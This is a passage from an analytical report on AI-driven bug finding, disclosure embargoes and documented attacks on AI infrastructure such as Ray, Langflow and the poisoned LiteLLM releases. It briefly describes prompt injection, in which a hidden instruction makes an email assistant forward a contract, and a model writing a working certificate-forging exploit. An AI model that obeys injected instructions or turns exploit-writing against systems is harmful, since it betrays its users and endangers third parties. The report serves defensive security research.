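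By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic had an interest in advertising its model, but others also reported large gains. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

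Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its figures for these projects show how much slower the later steps were.

| Step | Number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People check them | 1,752 |
| People confirm that they are real | 1,587 |
| People confirm that they are high or critical | 1,094 |
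| Anthropic reports them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patch them | 75 |

The 530 reports include about 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive the model's findings directly. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities.

The 75 patches, about 14% of the reported flaws, understate how many flaws the maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Anthropic still accepted that there was a shortage of labour. Severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and several maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

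Companies that own the code they scan can patch it faster because they do not have to find an unpaid maintainer, explain the problem to a stranger or agree on a publication date. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

### More rediscovery and faster attacks

If an attacker and a defender run similar models on the same code, they are likely to find some of the same flaws. This overlap undermines Rescorla's assumption that discovery is random. It strengthens the case for fixing the flaws that models find, because attackers with similar models would find them next. It also makes it riskier to leave those flaws unfixed during a long embargo.

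Nobody has established that the yearly rediscovery rate is close to 80%. Models may give different results between runs, and people direct them at different parts of a program. The Firefox results also suggest that a weaker model misses many flaws that a stronger one finds. A developer with the strongest model may therefore have a period when few others can find the same flaws. Anthropic expected that period to be short, since it said in May that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

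Even a low rate produces many rediscoveries when thousands of flaws are waiting for repair. Suppose that all 530 vulnerabilities Anthropic reported stayed secret and unfixed for 90 days. Someone else would find about eight of them at RAND's rate, about 28 at Herr and colleagues' upper rate, and about 174 at the illustrative 80% rate.

Attackers were already getting faster before these models appeared. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. This average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Most vulnerabilities are not in that group, so a typical flaw should not be expected to lead to an attack within a week. But an organisation that installs patches once a month will often be too late for the flaws that attackers do exploit.

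AI models could shorten the interval further by writing the attack as well as finding the flaw. A criminal could give such a model the old and new versions of a program and ask what the patch changed. Mythos Preview built a working attack on wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let someone forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's developers have patched the flaw. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both simulated multistep cyberattacks.

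### The burden of poor reports

AI has also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into a huge number of devices, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one in 20 of the reports it received in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

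Suppose it takes an hour to check a report. If one in 20 is real, a maintainer spends 20 hours for every vulnerability found. In the Glasswing scan, 90.6% of the severe findings that people checked were real, and at that rate the maintainer would spend just over an hour. AI bug-finding can produce either result, depending largely on the model and how carefully the sender uses it. Ending payments discourages people who send hundreds of reports hoping one earns money, but it also removes the reward for a researcher who has spent weeks on a real flaw.

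Even good reports add work, because someone at each affected organisation has to decide which ones matter. ICAT, the database that Rescorla used, added 1,307 vulnerabilities in 2002, while the CVE programme published about 40,000 in 2024. Part of the increase came from more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers, and a higher count does not show that software has become less secure.

### The Treasury clearinghouse

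The US government responded by ordering a central clearinghouse. The June 2 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse's tasks include coordinating searches for vulnerabilities, confirming findings, prioritizing repairs and helping distribute patches. FedScoop reported that the order recommends cooperation but does not require it.

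The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says it is meant to find flaws faster with frontier AI models and reduce duplicate scanning. According to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, the clearinghouse builds on systems the Treasury already ran. The order also tells CISA to give organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks access to government security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The government had not said which models.

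Better coordination would save work. If five companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainer could receive five reports of one flaw. A clearinghouse could combine them, confirm the flaw once and send a single report with a proposed patch. It could also estimate the rediscovery rate from the overlap between the companies' lists of flaws, which would provide much better evidence for choosing an embargo length.

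Like the EU's reporting platform, the clearinghouse would be a tempting target for spies. The Treasury has to consult the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers, and some researchers may worry that the agency will keep useful flaws for itself. Clear rules on who can see a report before the patch is ready would make people more willing to take part. Without money or staff for the maintainers, the clearinghouse would mainly help them prioritize their backlog.

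### How long should an embargo be?

Faster rediscovery and faster attacks are reasons to shorten the embargo, but a shorter embargo would give maintainers less time to work through their backlog. Anthropic's own policy keeps to the common convention and allows 90 days for a repair, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner.

A volunteer project that received ten valid reports a week but could fix only four would add six to its backlog each week. If it handled reports in the order they arrived, one received after three weeks would wait about a month for a fix, and one received after nine weeks would wait more than 90 days. With a 30-day deadline, the project would start missing deadlines about seven weeks in, when the reports from the end of the third week came due. Finders who kept to the deadline would then publish unfixed flaws.

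A deadline works best on a vendor that could repair a flaw sooner but prefers to spend its money on something else. The economic models describe this behaviour, and the studies of patch speed mostly concern companies that sell software. Volunteers who already spend all their available time on repairs cannot respond the same way. Some might abandon the project, which would leave its users worse off than a slow repair would.

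The most useful change would be to reduce the work that each report creates for maintainers. A company that finds flaws with AI could send a tested patch with each report and pay someone to help the maintainer review it. Large companies that build products on free libraries could contribute staff, since they benefit from the repairs. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually move its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. That is the right direction, because finding more vulnerabilities would do little for security if they weren't fixed.

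The order in which a project fixes flaws also matters. If only three of the ten weekly reports in the example concern severe flaws, the project can fix all three promptly and let the minor ones wait. A single 90-day deadline for every flaw gives it no reason to fix the severe ones first.

The length of an embargo could also depend on how easily someone else could find the flaw. Before agreeing on a date, the finder could run several widely available models on the same code. If one of them found the flaw within a few attempts, the finder should assume that attackers have it or soon will, and the vendor should treat the repair as an emergency. If only a restricted model found it, the vendor could have the full 90 days. The finder would need to repeat the test whenever a stronger model became public. Even if the widely available models missed the flaw, that would be weak evidence that attackers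 couldn't find it, because they can make far more attempts than the finder did.

Customers don't need time to install fixes for hosted AI products, but developing a fix can take months, as it did with EchoLeak. Until the fix is ready, the developer can sometimes reduce the danger by switching off the affected feature, such as an assistant's ability to read messages from outside the company.

Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the technical details. If an AI model can work out those details from the patch in hours, the delay no longer protects users from capable attackers, though it may still help against others. Rescorla cites earlier research in which break-ins stayed relatively low while only a description of a flaw was public, then rose sharply once attackers had ready-made tools. Finders could therefore tell users immediately that a patch is urgent but hold back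 working attack code for longer. Vendors could also install more updates automatically, so that fewer customers have to notice the warning and act on it.

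## Attacks on AI systems in use and what could have stopped them

Most of the well-documented attacks on AI systems went through the ordinary software around the model, such as tools for building AI applications and passing messages to models. That software has the same kinds of bugs as any other program, and attackers can exploit them without tricking a model.

### What attackers have exploited

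VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June 2026. Of these, 28, or about 6%, were in AI products. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, saw attackers use ten of the 28 against vulnerable computers it had put online as bait.

The report names 18 AI products but does not describe the flaw behind each of the 28 entries, so it doesn't show exactly how many involve software and how many involve models. The cases examined below include seven vulnerabilities in Ray, Langflow and LiteLLM that attackers exploited or tried to exploit, and three releases of LiteLLM that contained malware. All ten involve ordinary software rather than the model itself.

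A count of exploited CVEs doesn't measure how often attackers jailbreak models, because jailbreaks normally don't qualify for CVE numbers. The count would consist almost entirely of ordinary software bugs even if criminals jailbroke models every day.

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities also includes a growing number of AI tools. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agency added seven entries on September 2, 2026, including flaws in LiteLLM and in Starlette, a framework for building web services. But VulnCheck's bait computers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that CISA's catalogue is far from complete. Its own, fuller list is free, but the company sells other data on vulnerabilities.

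The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is less useful for counting attacks because it covers any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, including false statements by chatbots as well as thefts. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* took 320 incidents involving 47 AI vendors from this database, and they were just as mixed.

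Some attackers want to use a model at someone else's expense. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Pillar Security set up honeypots that looked like exposed model servers and recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days. The figure shows that attackers are searching for such servers, but a session on a honeypot has no victim, so the figure is weak evidence of how many real companies have lost anything.

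### Ray and the flaw its maker disputes

Ray is free software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many computers. The part of Ray that accepts jobs does not check who is sending them. If a company leaves that part reachable from the internet, an outsider can run programs on the company's machines and read the data there.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* describes a first series of attacks between September 2023 and March 2024 on organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other fields. The attacks exploited a flaw in Ray, CVE-2023-48022, which MITRE lists as unpatched. Ray's maker disputes that the flaw is a vulnerability, because the company never intended customers to run Ray outside a strictly controlled network.

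In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security company Oligo, reported that attackers were exploiting the same flaw again. The attackers were building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that spread to other machines by itself. By January 2026, several established botnets were using the flaw, according to *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026).

The second campaign came about 20 months after the first became public, so a lack of disclosure does not explain it. The maker has a point about intended use, since a tool for running its users' code will always be dangerous if strangers can use it. But many customers evidently did not follow the advice, and the software could refuse jobs from strangers unless a customer deliberately turned that check off.

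Cattell and colleagues proposed an appeals panel and a "common use" clause for AI flaws, which would suit this kind of dispute. If Ray's maker had joined such a scheme and the panel had ruled against it, the flaw would at least have been harder to dismiss.

An audit of Ray before release could have ended in the same disagreement if the maker had decided the scope. An audit of a company that runs Ray would have had a better chance of preventing the attacks, because checking which machines are reachable from the internet is a basic step. The American state laws would not have required that company audit, since they cover large frontier developers rather than the biopharmaceutical companies and universities that use AI software.

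### Langflow and the fixes that weren't enough

Langflow is a popular tool for building AI agents. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that an outsider without an account could make a Langflow server run code they sent it. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8 and affects versions before 1.3.0 (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). NIST's record shows that CISA added it to the catalog on May 5, 2025, and gave federal agencies until May 26 to deal with it.

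Version 1.3.0 was already available by then, so customers attacked after the listing could have prevented the attacks by updating. Attacks may have begun before some customers had a chance to update. Unlike Microsoft with Copilot, Langflow's developers cannot fix every copy themselves, because many customers run the software on their own servers.

An audit before release would probably have caught this flaw. Security testers routinely send requests without logging in to see which ones a server accepts, and this server ran the code it received.

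Customers who did install version 1.3.0 closed the first hole but were still exposed to another serious flaw. In August 2026, CISA listed CVE-2026-9198, which also lets outsiders run code in Langflow without an account. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) gives the affected versions as 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, so the flaw was already in 1.3.0 and stayed in Langflow for more than a year.

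Attackers have exploited at least three other Langflow flaws. CISA added one, CVE-2025-34291, to its catalogue in May 2026. GajShield describes it as a failure to check properly where a request comes from. VulnCheck saw attackers use the other two to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines. Neither was in CISA's catalogue when VulnCheck published its report, so an organisation that relied on the catalogue to decide what to fix first could have missed both.

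Disclosure deals with flaws one at a time, as people find them. After the 2025 attacks, Langflow's developers would have benefited from an audit that looked for similar mistakes in every part of the program that can run code. It might have found CVE-2026-9198 before attackers did.

### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is free software that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. It often handles the credentials for all of those services, so an attacker who compromises it can gain access to many accounts at once.

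On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to an outside server.

The attackers probably got in through a security tool. LiteLLM used a scanner called Trivy to check its software for vulnerabilities. Trivy's maintainer says that someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the scanner on March 19, TechInformed reports. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses that let the problem spread to LiteLLM:

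- The build system did not insist on a particular, known version of Trivy.
- Every step of the build ran in the same environment, so the scanner could reach material meant for other steps.
- That environment held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

A disclosure programme had little chance of stopping this attack, because the attackers did not need a bug in LiteLLM's own code. An outside researcher might have noticed the careless use of Trivy, but few people look for such problems. Testing the finished product before release would not have helped either, since the attackers bypassed the release process and uploaded their own versions. An audit of how the company built and published its software should have covered all three weaknesses.

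The damage is hard to measure. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) takes its number from an AI-generated summary, and an organisation can be exposed without losing any data. Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, did confirm a breach. Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have revealed information about those customers' secret AI projects. If so, an audit of OpenAI's network would have missed the risk unless it also covered OpenAI's suppliers.

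### LiteLLM's certificates and the second attack

LiteLLM had claimed two common security credentials before the March attack. One was a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm examines a company's controls. The other was certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The company obtained both with help from a startup called Delve.

Delve has been accused of generating fake evidence and using auditors who treated audits as a formality, according to Digital Today. Its founder denies the allegations. Delve says that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can use their own auditor. The allegations do not establish that anything in LiteLLM's reports was false.

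Even honest assessments might not have prevented the attack. Both kinds cover a company's controls in general, so a competent assessor could have reviewed staff passwords and access to customer data without checking which version of a scanner the build system downloaded. Customers who saw the certificates on LiteLLM's website could not tell whether the assessor had checked this.

After the attack, LiteLLM replaced Delve with a competitor, Vanta, and said it would choose its own independent auditor. It later reported in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new assessment. This removes the doubts about Delve, but not the conflict of interest of a company choosing its own auditor.

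The company also rebuilt its release process. It separated the steps, began replacing permanent credentials with temporary ones and started signing releases so customers could verify where they came from. LiteLLM's incident reports describe how its own system then built, signed and published a malicious version on October 21, 2026. The signature didn't protect customers, because it correctly showed the release came from LiteLLM.

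The second attack also reached some customers who had been safe the first time. In March, people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged version of the software, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. In October, the malicious release also went to the registries that host those images. LiteLLM initially said the attacker had to defeat several independent controls.

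Google's Mandiant had helped investigate the March attack, and the security firm Veria Labs was reviewing improvements to the release process. LiteLLM's announcement of its new SOC 2 report is undated, so it is unclear whether the assessment came before the October attack. Either way, an assessor who checks that each control exists may not discover how an attacker could get past all of them. A red team could have tested this by trying to publish a harmless but unauthorised release under LiteLLM's name.

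### A flaw that the bug bounty caught

In another case involving LiteLLM, disclosure may have prevented harm. A researcher used the company's bug bounty to report CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the part of LiteLLM's gateway that checks whether a caller has a valid key. An attacker could potentially read stored information by inserting database commands into a request. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* says the company fixed the flaw in a stable release before publishing its advisory.

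Attackers tried to exploit the flaw shortly after publication, according to research by the security company Sysdig, cited by Penligent. They targeted the parts of the database that hold keys and other credentials. Sysdig saw no confirmed use of stolen keys afterwards.

Customers who had already updated were safe from these attempts. The attackers learned where to look from the advisory, and there is no evidence that they would have found the flaw by themselves. If they had found it first, nobody would have had a fix. Disclosure probably helped customers who updated quickly and increased the danger for those who did not.

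The bounty also led to the discovery of a flaw that an expert review had apparently missed. In late March, LiteLLM said that, based on its investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without valid credentials. Versions with the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, were already in use, and it was in the step that checks those credentials. The review had started only days earlier and was still under way, which shows that a quick review can rule out little.

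The case also shows a conflict between advice to stay on one version, which avoids malicious updates, and advice to update, which provides security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM told customers to stay on a known safe version, such as 1.82.6. That version was free of the malware but contained CVE-2026-42208.

Waiting a day or two before installing any update would solve most of this problem. PyPI quarantined the March releases within about 40 minutes, and LiteLLM withdrew the October release the same day, so customers who waited would have avoided both. They could install an urgent security fix sooner after confirming that it was genuine.

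### Where the chain broke

The table applies the same questions to each case.

| Case | Did anyone report the flaw before the attacks? | Was a fix available? | Which link broke? | What could have mended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, 2025 | Yes | No, the maker disputes the flaw | Repair | An appeals panel, or audits of the companies that run Ray |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Unclear | Yes, by the time CISA listed it | Installation | An audit before release, or automatic updates |
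| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No known report | No | Discovery | An audit of the build system |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No known report | No | Discovery | A red-team attack on the release system |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Yes | Yes | None for customers who updated | The bug bounty worked |

Five cases are too few to show how often each step fails, and three of them involve the same company. In VulnCheck's data, which covers all kinds of software, about 23% of the 495 vulnerabilities showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. In those cases, customers who waited for the announcement were too late, so only earlier discovery by an auditor, or by a researcher who reported the flaw privately, could have protected them.

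At the other extreme, about 30% of the vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation. More auditing or faster reporting would have made little difference to most of these. Where a fix existed, the attacks succeeded because people had not installed it or had kept using products that nobody maintained.

### Why a lack of known attacks proves little

A prompt injection may leave far fewer traces than an attack on a server, which often leaves signs such as an unfamiliar program or a sudden rise in computing costs. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward a contract, the company's records may show only that an authorised assistant sent an email, which is part of its normal work. The assistant's developer may have more detailed logs, but it has little commercial reason to search them for victims and publish the results.

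Suppose that attackers succeed 50 times against email assistants, using prompt injection, and 50 times against ordinary servers. The assistants' owners notice 10% of the attacks and publish 20% of those they notice, so each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public hears of none is about 36%. If the servers' owners notice half of the attacks and publish 40% of those, the chance that the public hears of none is about one in 70,000. An observer could conclude that attackers never use prompt injection, even though it succeeded as often as the attacks on servers.

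The same problem affects EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. To judge Microsoft's statement that the flaw had affected no customers, readers would need to know whether the company searched its logs, how far back the logs went and what the company looked for.

Even victims of conventional attacks often don't disclose them. More than a week after the March attack on LiteLLM, the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the wider hacking campaign. If the OECD's figure is roughly right, thousands of others either lost nothing, did not know what they had lost or chose not to disclose it.

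Low exploitation figures for flaws found by AI need the same caution. VulnCheck traced 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and found evidence that attackers had exploited only one. Early repair may have protected people from the rest, but the result is also close to what one would expect from ordinary vulnerabilities. VulnCheck recorded about 1.4 newly exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 CVEs published in the same period. If each of the 126 had a 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers exploited one or none would be nearly half. More attacks may also come to light later.

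### What data would allow a comparison

To compare AI products, researchers first need to know how many flaws there are to exploit. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs, of which only 3,257 have severity scores. VulnCheck's 28 exploited flaws equal about 0.5% of the 6,086, but this is not a meaningful exploitation rate because VulnCheck's count covers half a year, Trend Micro's covers a different period, and the two companies may define an AI product differently.

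A better dataset would follow a fixed group of AI products over several years. For each flaw, it would record who found it first, when the developer learned of it, when a fix became available, how quickly customers installed the fix, and when the first known attack occurred. It would also record whether an audit had covered the affected part of the product. Researchers could then compare how many flaws attackers found first in audited and unaudited products, adjusting for how widely people used each product and how much its developer spent on security.

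Security companies can already scan the internet to count the servers that still run a vulnerable version of Langflow or leave Ray open to outsiders. Repeating the scan each week after an advisory would show how quickly customers respond, without waiting for attacks.

For hosted assistants, only the developer can do the equivalent. After it fixes a prompt injection, it could search its logs for earlier uses of the same method and publish how many it found and the period it searched. An outside auditor could check the search without revealing customers' messages. Finding no earlier uses in such a search would be much more informative than a company's statement that it knows of no attacks.

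The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires reports that should improve the figures on attacks against installed software. But the Act doesn't normally cover assistants that people reach only through a web browser, so researchers who rely on these reports alone will again see many attacks on ordinary software and few on hosted AI assistants.
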